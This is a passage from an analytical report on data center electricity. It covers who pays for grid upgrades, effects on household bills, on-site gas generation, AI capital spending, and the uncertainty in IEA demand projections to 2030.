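Owners are reluctant to agree because idle chips cost them far more than electricity does. A company that rents out space may not know which tenants' work could wait, and its contracts may penalize interruptions. Batteries or backup generators could cover those hours instead. A faster connection is a much stronger incentive than a payment for cutting demand, since a year without power could cost the owner of a fully equipped 1 GW site about $9 billion.

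### Ways to pay for the power supply

| Method | Who provides the money | Who bears the cost if the data center uses less power than planned |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated rates | Utility | Mostly other customers |
| Connection charge | Data center developer | The developer, for the work it paid for |
| Large-user tariff | Utility | The data center, up to its minimum payment or exit fee, then other customers |
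| Power purchase agreement | Power plant owner | The data center company if it must buy a fixed amount, otherwise the plant owner |
| On-site generation | Data center developer | The developer and its lenders |

**Regulated rates.** A utility raises money from lenders and shareholders, builds the upgrade, and asks a regulator for permission to add the yearly cost to its rates. That cost includes interest, a profit for shareholders and gradual repayment of the capital. In the Texas model, $32.42 billion of grid work costs customers $2.719 billion a year, or about 8.4% of the investment. If the data center uses less power than planned, the utility spreads the same cost over fewer sales and everyone's rates rise. A regulator can stop the utility from recovering imprudent spending, and shareholders then take the loss.

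A "shallow" connection charge covers only the direct link between the site and the grid. A "deep" charge also covers reinforcement elsewhere on the network that the new user makes necessary. According to Spencer and Singh, data centers in Ireland and Singapore pay direct connection costs, while those in California and the PJM region of the eastern United States also pay for applicable grid upgrades. A deep charge protects other customers better because, if the project later shrinks, the developer has already paid for the reinforcement.

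**Large-user tariffs** are rates with conditions that ordinary customers don't face. A data center may have to post collateral, follow a schedule for increasing its demand, pay a minimum bill for up to 20 years, and pay a fee if it leaves early. Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed some combination of these terms. Citing research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that the number of such tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025. The average size at which they apply has risen too, which could leave more medium-sized data centers on ordinary rates.

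Virginia's new rate class takes effect in January 2027 and covers users above 25 MW with a load factor above 75%. Data centers typically reach that load factor, but a few could fall just short. In Canada, Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centers above 5 MW about twice what large users pay now. Few US states have passed laws that make data centers cover their full costs, and Georgia's legislature dropped a bill that would have banned utilities from passing those costs on to other customers.

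In a power purchase agreement (PPA), a company agrees to buy electricity from a particular plant for many years, usually at a fixed price. The plant's owner can then borrow against that income to build or refurbish the plant. Technology companies signed about 40% of the world's corporate PPAs for renewables in 2025, according to the IEA. Those signed for data centers that year covered more than 40 TWh.

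If the data center uses less power than planned, a buyer with a fixed commitment still has to pay but can resell the surplus. For example, a company that agreed to pay $80 per megawatt-hour for 1 TWh a year but could resell it for only $50 would lose $30 million a year.

Technology companies have signed power purchase agreements for about 7 GW from existing nuclear plants, and most of these are firm commitments. They have also signed looser agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, a new type not yet in commercial service. If the companies pulled out of these looser agreements, the reactor developers would bear much of the loss.

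A PPA also doesn't cover the cost of the grid between the plant and the data center. The plant may be far away and may not generate when the data center needs power, so other plants often supply what the site uses. A PPA with an existing plant may add no new supply, and if a data center beside that plant takes its output directly, other customers may face higher prices.

With on-site generation, the developer pays for the plant and is left with idle turbines if the computers need less power. Other customers can still feel the effects. If a data center already on the grid switches to its own plant, the utility has to recover the cost of the network from fewer sales.

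### A $1 billion grid upgrade

Suppose a region's one million households need 2 GW at the hour of highest demand, and its businesses need another 2 GW. The utility spends $1 billion on an upgrade for a data center that has reserved 1 GW. At the 8.4% from the Texas model, the upgrade costs $84 million a year.

Under ordinary rates, every customer pays in proportion to its demand at the peak. Under the minimum payment in this example, the data center must pay for at least 80% of the power it reserved. The table shows what households pay toward the upgrade each year.

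| Data center's actual peak | Ordinary rates | Ordinary rates with a minimum payment | Tariff that charges the data center for the whole upgrade, with a minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $33.6 million (40%) | $33.6 million (40%) | $0 |
| 0.5 GW | $37.3 million (44%) | $35.0 million (42%) | $8.4 million (10%) |
| None | $42.0 million (50%) | $35.0 million (42%) | $8.4 million (10%) |

With one million households, each $1 million in the table is $1 per household. The last row assumes the data center keeps making its minimum payments or pays an exit fee worth the same amount.

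A minimum payment does little by itself, because under ordinary rates the data center's share is only a fifth of the upgrade's cost. Most of the protection comes from charging the data center for the whole upgrade. The minimum payment then keeps most of that money coming in if demand falls short.

The length of the commitment matters too, because a data center could meet a 20-year commitment in full, close, and leave other customers with at least half of the capital cost. A cost of 8.4% a year is what a utility would pay on a 40-year loan at 8% interest. After 20 years of equal payments, it would still owe $823 million of the $1 billion, because the early payments are mostly interest. If it instead repaid the same amount of capital each year, it would still owe $500 million.

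### Effects on household bills

The example so far leaves out the existing grid, which the data center would also help pay for. Suppose that grid costs $500 million a year and households pay half, or $250 million. Under ordinary rates, a data center that used its full 1 GW would raise the total cost to $584 million but lower the households' share to 40%, or $234 million. Each household would save about $16 a year. If the data center reached only 0.5 GW, each household would pay about $10 more a year. Households would break even if the data center's demand peaked at about 0.67 GW. Even at full use, households would pay more if the upgrade cost more than about $1.5 billion.

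Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that in the United States, the savings from spreading fixed costs over more electricity sales have outweighed the cost of new equipment. They estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%, and that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered prices for the average household customer by 6%.

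Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose states where power is cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore use the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centers would go. They argue that, after allowing for population and economic output, the highway plan affects electricity prices only through data centers. The prediction is fairly weak by the usual statistical standard, so the 6% is uncertain. A test designed for weak predictors still rules out a price increase, if the assumption about highways holds.

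Other studies find that data centers raised electricity prices. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working paper covering 2010 to 2024 finds that they raised household prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The estimated increase for all retail customers was 2.7%, with 5.6% at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives.

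Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised household electricity prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40. These amounts were about 4% of the total increase in household prices over the period and 15% of the increase in industrial prices. The researchers found a clear increase from sites that rent space to other businesses, but not from sites belonging to the largest technology companies.

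The table shows the results as changes in a monthly bill for 1,000 kWh. For the two percentages, it uses the average US household price in July 2026, 18.31 cents per kWh.

| Study | Years and place | Effect on the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2019 to 2024, United States | About $12 lower |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania | 2020 to 2025, 42 US utilities | $1.70 higher |
| MIT | 2010 to 2024, United States | About $4 higher |
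| Zhou and colleagues | 2030, model of Texas | $16.40 higher |

The three studies of past prices cover overlapping years, so much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in methods and in the utilities studied. They also provide little evidence about what happens when spare capacity runs out. Watten and colleagues warn that future supply constraints could reverse their result.

The PJM region, which includes the large data center cluster in northern Virginia, may already be an example. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in a future year, and prices reached the regulatory cap in two successive auctions. The region's market monitor identified expected data center demand as a key cause, although connection delays and rule changes also contributed. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that demand growth is associated with lower prices across the United States,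 but proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM. Customers there pay for capacity based on forecast demand, even if some of the data centers never open.

Data centers can also raise bills through the wholesale market, where utilities and other suppliers buy electricity. The most expensive plant needed at a given moment usually sets the price for all the power sold then, so extra demand can raise what existing customers pay for the power they already use. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates that by 2025 data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationwide and by 15% in northern Virginia, EconoTimes reports.

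In the Texas model, wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase in household costs, or 1.12 of the 1.64 cents per kWh. Grid upgrades account for the other 0.52 cents, even though data centers pay about 30% of the cost of those upgrades. The total increase would be 1.87 cents if data centers paid none of that cost, and would still be 1.12 cents if they paid all of it. Allowing gas plants beside the data centers would help households more, lowering the increase to 0.92 cents.

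The model assumes that developers build every announced project, and it covers only May to October. Traders seem to expect less pressure on prices. In March 2026, prices in contracts for Texas electricity delivered through 2030 were fairly flat, according to Spencer and Singh. But a smaller build-out would shrink the price increase less than proportionally. With only a quarter of the announced demand, the model's wholesale increase is still 0.67 cents.

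US household electricity prices rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Latitude Media. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a Columbia University literature review supported by Google's charitable arm, attributes the rise to a range of regional factors rather than demand growth alone.

Even when a data center lowers the average cost of the grid, customers may not see the savings. Burgess's *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (2026) argues that some utilities are trying to set rates using new costs but older, lower sales figures. In the example above, a utility that counted the full $584 million of costs but only the original 4 GW of demand would charge households $292 million instead of $234 million. It would also collect the data center's payments, and could keep the surplus until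 the regulator next reviewed its rates.

Seven large technology companies signed a nonbinding White House pledge in March 2026 to protect households from these costs, and more than 300 organizations have now joined. Anthropic, an AI company, has separately said it will pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and cover any price increases the centers cause for consumers.

### On-site gas plants

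Developers who can't wait for the grid are planning their own power plants, almost all of them gas-fired and in the United States. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to track 63 such plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW.

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Preparing the site | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | 5% |

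By February 2026, work had begun on about 13 GW, less than the low end of the IEA's projection of 15 to 27 GW by 2030. Reaching even the low end therefore depends on projects that had not started by then or that the satellites did not track. Because some turbines would be spares, the projected capacity would serve only 9 to 20 GW of data center demand. In the United States, it would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data center capacity.

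On-site gas power is also expensive. If each turbine is available 85% of the time, the electricity costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, at least three times the lowest US grid prices for large industrial users. At $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $60, electricity for a 1 GW site would cost about $920 million more a year. That could be worth paying to avoid an idle year, but only if the gas plant were ready before the grid connection. This is doubtful because the wait for new turbines is five years or more.

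Some developers use on-site turbines only until the grid is ready. A data center in Tennessee, the largest so far to run mainly on its own power, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines. Its owner scaled them back after a 150 MW grid connection became available, with 150 MW of batteries as backup.

Rapid swings in AI power demand make on-site plants harder to run. Thousands of chips working on the same task calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange data, so their power use rises and falls together. These swings last from microseconds to several minutes. They can strain turbines and make them less efficient, and at grid-connected sites they can disturb the voltage for other users.

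Covering one swing takes very little energy. If a block of servers jumps from 6 MW to 30 MW, storage has to supply only about 96 kWh, roughly what a large electric car battery holds, before a 100 MW turbine catches up. However, it has to deliver 24 MW almost instantly and repeatedly. Data center operators therefore use capacitors for the fastest changes and batteries for the longer ones, which protects the batteries from wear. Software can also smooth demand by giving the chips unnecessary work during pauses, but this wastes electricity. Some grid operators have begun to limit how quickly large users may change their demand, so a site may need storage even if it never builds a power plant.

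## How firm are the spending and demand projections?

The figures for 2026 are fairly firm, because by the end of September four of the largest builders had spent about 70% of the year's planned capex. The figures for 2030 are much less certain. In the IEA's cases, data centers use from 670 to about 1,250 TWh that year, compared with about 1,000 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario. The outcome depends on whether companies can raise the money and build the sites, and on how much power each dollar of hardware uses. If data center spending fell by a third after 2028, electricity use in 2030 would be roughly 820 to 890 TWh, and much of the cost of the power plants and lines built for demand that did not materialize would still be unpaid.

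### Raising the money

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the spending plans that four hyperscalers give their investors.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175 to $185 billion | $195 to $205 billion |
| Meta | $115 to $135 billion | $135 to $145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
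| Total | over $640 billion | $720 to $740 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Their full-year plans leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, so they could meet those plans even if spending stayed at its third-quarter level. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is weak evidence of a change in demand.

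Some later spending is already under contract. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an automated market news item, reports that these four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion over the coming years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for over $1 trillion of that, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier. The total includes leases and energy purchases as well as equipment, and some of the commitments probably run past 2030, so it can't be counted as three-quarters of the IEA's $4 trillion. The commitments still make it harder for the companies to cut back quickly.

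Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centers with cash from their businesses. In 2026, capex will absorb almost all of that cash, according to Spencer and Singh, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That equals about 40% of the four companies' planned capex. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a customer.

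Share prices fell sharply soon after the companies gave their October guidance. The technology-heavy US Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and can make lenders more cautious. The smaller "neo-clouds" are more exposed than the hyperscalers because they have less cash from other businesses.

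### Whether revenue will cover it

Growing demand for AI supports the case for the spending. In April 2026, the IEA wrote that major AI model providers had reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year before. Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong cloud growth in October, which Miller (2026) attributes to AI in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*. Chittum (2026) also finds strong demand for AI, alongside "monstrous" spending, in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The memory shortage and the late deliveries to Microsoft suggest that limited supply is holding back growth at least as much as a lack of customers.

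The case against depends on how much the hardware must earn before it becomes obsolete. Suppose 70% of the $4 trillion buys computing equipment that lasts five years, and the rest buys buildings and other assets that last 20. To recover the cost with a 7% return, the owners would need about $800 billion a year after running costs:

$2.8 trillion × 24.4% + $1.2 trillion × 9.4% ≈ $0.80 trillion

If AI accounts for three-quarters of this, its revenue has to reach about $600 billion a year. An industry starting from a hypothetical $40 billion a year would get there in under two years if its revenue kept growing fivefold a year. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take almost four years, which is most of the equipment's useful life.

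Falling prices make the target harder to reach. The cost of producing a given amount of AI text has dropped by orders of magnitude over several years, and competition tends to make companies pass these savings on to customers. Sales volumes then have to grow faster than prices fall for revenue to grow.

The hyperscalers could still justify some spending that earns less than 7%, because AI also protects their existing search, advertising and software businesses. But lenders to a company without such businesses depend on AI revenue alone for repayment.

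### Getting the sites built

The IEA believes that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, despite the surge in investment. In April 2026, it moved its highest case for the years to 2030 closer to its central one. Shortages limit how far construction can exceed the central projection but don't prevent it from falling short, so the main physical risk up to 2030 is that companies build less than planned.

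New shortages can also appear with little warning. Chip factories use helium for cooling, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Chip makers have relied on stockpiles and other suppliers since then.

Local opposition has stopped or slowed some projects. Spencer and Singh cite Data Center Watch, a group that tracks this opposition, which counted 20 US projects worth $98 billion that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. According to 金融界's *普华永道预计2050年全球数据中心累计投资31.6万亿美元* (2026), an item about the PwC study, community opposition had shelved 75 projects worth $130 billion in 2026 by early September. The counts may use different definitions and cover different places, so they do not establish a trend.

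At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion would pay for about 3 GW, a small fraction of the 112 GW that the IEA expects companies to add by 2030. Some developers will also move stalled projects elsewhere. Opposition could have a larger effect if it led US states to withdraw tax breaks, which at least 37 offered in late 2025.

Companies also cancel projects for their own reasons. After examining its forecasts, Microsoft dropped projects that would have used 2 GW, according to *AI Uses Energy, AI Saves Energy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In China, officials including the president have warned against overinvestment, and developers have canceled many projects.

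Lists of planned projects are a poor guide to what companies will build. In Texas, large users' requests for grid connections rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is only 85 GW. About three-quarters of the 2024 requests came from data centers. Cyprus Mail (2025) reports concerns that some requests to utilities are duplicates. The IEA's projection avoids most of this problem because it starts from expected server shipments, and each server can go to only one site.

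### How much power a dollar buys

Electricity demand could differ from the projection even if companies spend exactly $4 trillion and finish every site. Bank of America estimates that a data center costs $49 million per megawatt, including $31.4 million for servers, EconoTimes reports. At that price, $1 billion buys about 20 MW, which would use 0.13 TWh a year running at an average of 75% of capacity. That is about $7.5 billion per TWh of annual demand, close to the $8 billion implied by the IEA's November figures.

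The ratio changes when server prices change. If memory becomes more expensive, the same server costs more but uses no more power. Computing per watt for leading AI chips has risen by 30% to 40% a year, but the effect of better chips on spending and electricity use is harder to predict because it depends on what manufacturers charge for the improvement and how buyers respond.

The table starts from a 1,000 MW data center that costs $49 billion. Its servers then do 35% more computing per watt, cost 35% more per megawatt, or both.

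| Change | Buyer's choice | Spending | Power | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient, same price per MW | Keep the budget | $49 billion | 1,000 MW | 35% more |
| More efficient, same price per MW | Keep the amount of computing | $36 billion | 741 MW | Same |
| More efficient, higher price per MW | Keep the budget | $49 billion | 817 MW | 10% more |
| More efficient, higher price per MW | Keep the amount of computing | $44 billion | 741 MW | Same |
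| No more efficient, higher price per MW | Keep the budget | $49 billion | 817 MW | 18% less |

The same $49 billion can therefore buy 1,000 MW or 817 MW, depending on the server price. At the higher price, the whole $4 trillion would increase electricity demand by about 410 TWh rather than 500 TWh.

So far, buyers have responded to efficiency gains by using far more computing. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

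Simple chatbot questions cannot account for the projected growth. Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion questions a day, at a deliberately high 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centers use now. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use much more, about 50 watt-hours per task by one estimate for an agent with step-by-step reasoning. Ten billion such tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year, more than a third of what data centers use now.

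The demand projection therefore depends heavily on how often people and companies will use agents, video generation and other intensive services. AI companies have disclosed how much energy a typical question uses, but not how they expect to divide their future capacity among these uses, so outside forecasters have little to check the projection against.

### The IEA's range and its revisions

The agency's special reports on AI have four cases. The Base Case is the central projection. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and suppliers gradually overcome the bottlenecks. In the Headwinds Case, adoption is slower, AI companies struggle to make money, and local constraints delay construction. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for digital services is the same as in the Base Case, but meeting it takes less electricity.

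| Case | Electricity use in 2030 | Electricity use in 2035 | Power investment, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 670 TWh | 700 TWh | about $0.5 trillion |
| Base | 945 TWh | about 1,200 TWh | $0.8 trillion |
| Lift-Off | about 1,250 TWh | 1,700 TWh | about $1 trillion |

The electricity figures are from April 2025. The 2030 figure for Lift-Off follows from the IEA's statement that consumption triples from 415 TWh in 2024. The 2035 figure for the Base Case follows from the 45% gap that PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports between the central and highest cases.

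The range is wider in percentage terms for growth than for total use, and growth determines how many new power plants the sector needs. Use in 2030 is 29% lower in the Headwinds Case than in the Base Case, but growth from 2025, when use was 485 TWh, is 60% lower. In the five years after 2030, use in the Headwinds Case grows by only 30 TWh.

The April 2026 update raised the Base Case for 2030 from 945 to 950 TWh. The only significant revision was to lower the Lift-Off case in the near term, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of the 2025 report. The IEA left the Headwinds and High Efficiency cases largely unchanged, although they now diverge from the central case somewhat later. It also thinks demand could be higher than projected after 2030, once new factories and grid connections ease the bottlenecks. The main risk to the projection may therefore be too little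 construction before 2030 and more demand than expected afterward.

Since the first report, investment has grown faster than the demand projection.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World data center investment | about $500 billion in 2024 | $565 billion in 2025 | 13% |
| Four companies' capex plans for 2026 | over $640 billion in January | $720 to $740 billion in October | up to 16% |
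| Projected electricity use in 2030 | 945 TWh in April 2025 | about 1,000 TWh in November 2026 | 6% |

These changes are more consistent than they look. The 2025 projection already had electricity use growing by almost 15% a year, so a 13% rise in investment was no reason to raise that projection. Investment had also nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to an article by IEA staff in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication.

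The surge in 2026 spending is harder to reconcile with a 6% revision. Higher memory prices explain part of it. Companies also pay for some equipment and construction well before a site opens, and the shortages delay openings further. The IEA judged that these factors roughly offset the extra spending. If so, some of the electricity demand from 2026 spending will come later than the budgets suggest; otherwise, the projection for 2030 is too low.

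Even the 6% may overstate the change. The 2025 report also estimated the generation needed to supply data centers in 2030, which was already above 1,000 TWh. Generation is higher than consumption because some power is lost on the way. The press reports describe the November figure as consumption, but it is rounded, and a reporter could easily confuse the two measures.

### The forecasting record

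The best-known criticism of the IEA's record concerns solar power. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, compared successive Outlooks with actual solar installations and showed that annual installations repeatedly leveled off in the scenarios but kept rising in reality. The agency usually replies that its scenarios are not forecasts, but investors and governments use them as forecasts. A similar error would make the data center figure too low.

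An early IEA estimate for data centers looks too high. In *Electricity 2024*, the agency projected that data centers and cryptocurrency could use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, excluding cryptocurrency, so the 2026 total will almost certainly fall below the top of that range.

The Outlook's demand projections can also change between editions by more than the total electricity data centers use. The 2024 edition raised the base-case projection of world electricity demand by 2,200 TWh, or 6%, from the previous year's edition, Latitude Media reported. That increase is more than four times what data centers use today.

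The special reports on AI have a good but short record. The 17% growth in 2025 was in line with the agency's projection, but one year is weak evidence about 2030, particularly because data center demand has slowed unexpectedly before. Data centers used twice as much electricity in 2005 as in 2000, and their consumption doubled again in the five years to 2022. Growth slowed after both periods as operators cut costs with more efficient software and hardware.

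Some critics object to the agency's advice more than its numbers. Bentley, writing for PC Gamer, quotes one who accuses the IEA of making a gift to the Trump administration and technology companies instead of advising governments how to regulate data centers.

### Short-lived chips and long-lived power plants

A company that buys chips has to earn back their cost within a few years, before they need replacing, while the owner of a power plant or transmission line spreads the cost over decades. The table below shows the annual cost of each $1 billion at 7%, with equal payments over an assumed lifetime.

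| Asset | Lifetime | Cost per year | Still unpaid after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 5 years | $244 million | $0 |
| Data center building | 20 years | $94 million | $860 million |
| Gas plant | 30 years | $81 million | $939 million |
| Transmission line | 40 years | $75 million | $971 million |

When a data center's first set of chips is paid off, the utility has recovered less than 3% of the capital cost of the power line that supplies it. If the data center's owner then decides not to buy another set, the owner loses the remaining value of the building, while the utility still has 35 years of payments to recover.

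A minimum-payment contract moves part of this risk back to the data center, but the protection lasts only as long as the company that signed it can pay. A 20-year commitment from Microsoft is worth more than one from a neo-cloud that might not survive a fall in AI spending.

Timing is also a problem when demand is strong. A utility has to commit to a power line years before it knows how many chips the data center will hold. Waiting for certainty delays the line, but if the utility builds early, other customers may have to pay for capacity the data center doesn't use.

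Financial markets also connect the two kinds of investment. Spencer and Singh find that shares in makers of gas turbines and grid equipment, and in US nuclear companies, have moved more closely with AI shares since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A fall in AI shares could make factory expansion more expensive for these companies, even though most of the world's demand for their equipment does not come from AI. The researchers find no significant change for US utilities.

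### If spending falls by a third after 2028

Suppose data center investment follows the smooth path to $4 trillion until 2028, when it reaches $790 billion, then falls by a third to about $530 billion in both 2029 and 2030. The total for 2026 to 2030 would be $3.2 trillion instead of $4 trillion.

The effect on electricity depends on how much of the remaining money replaces old equipment. If 70% of the investment in 2024 and 2025 bought equipment that lasts five years, replacing it in 2029 and 2030 would cost about $750 billion. The table compares a case in which all spending adds capacity with one in which operators replace that equipment first. Both cases assume that electricity use on the original path doubles smoothly from 500 TWh in 2025, reaching about 760 TWh in 2028.

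| | All spending adds capacity | Operators replace old equipment first |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending on new capacity, 2029 and 2030 | $1.87 trillion | $1.12 trillion |
| Spending on new capacity after the fall | $1.05 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
| Reduction | 44% | 73% |
| Growth in electricity use, 2028 to 2030 | 136 TWh instead of 242 TWh | 66 TWh instead of 242 TWh |
| Electricity use in 2030 | about 890 TWh | about 820 TWh |

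The reduction exceeds a third even in the first column because spending was expected to keep growing. It is much larger in the second because replacement takes up most of the smaller budget. Operators could avoid some replacement by running old servers for longer. Electricity use would also respond more slowly than the table shows, since companies would still be opening sites they had paid for by 2028. Even the lower result is well above the 670 TWh of the Headwinds Case, in which growth slows earlier.

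Utilities and power companies would have been building for 1,000 TWh. The earlier regional estimates imply a cost of roughly $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion per terawatt-hour, so the missing 110 to 180 TWh corresponds to about $50 billion to $160 billion of power plants and grid work, assuming the companies had committed to all of it before spending fell. At the Texas model's rate of 8.4% a year, those plants and grid work would cost $4 billion to $13 billion annually, whether or not data centers used the power.

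Other users would eventually need much of this capacity. World electricity demand is growing by about 1,050 TWh a year, so the surplus equals no more than about two months of growth. But a gas plant in Virginia cannot meet new demand in India. The IEA expects data centers to account for half of demand growth in the United States to 2030, so other customers there would take much longer to absorb the surplus. A power line built to a single site might never serve another large user.
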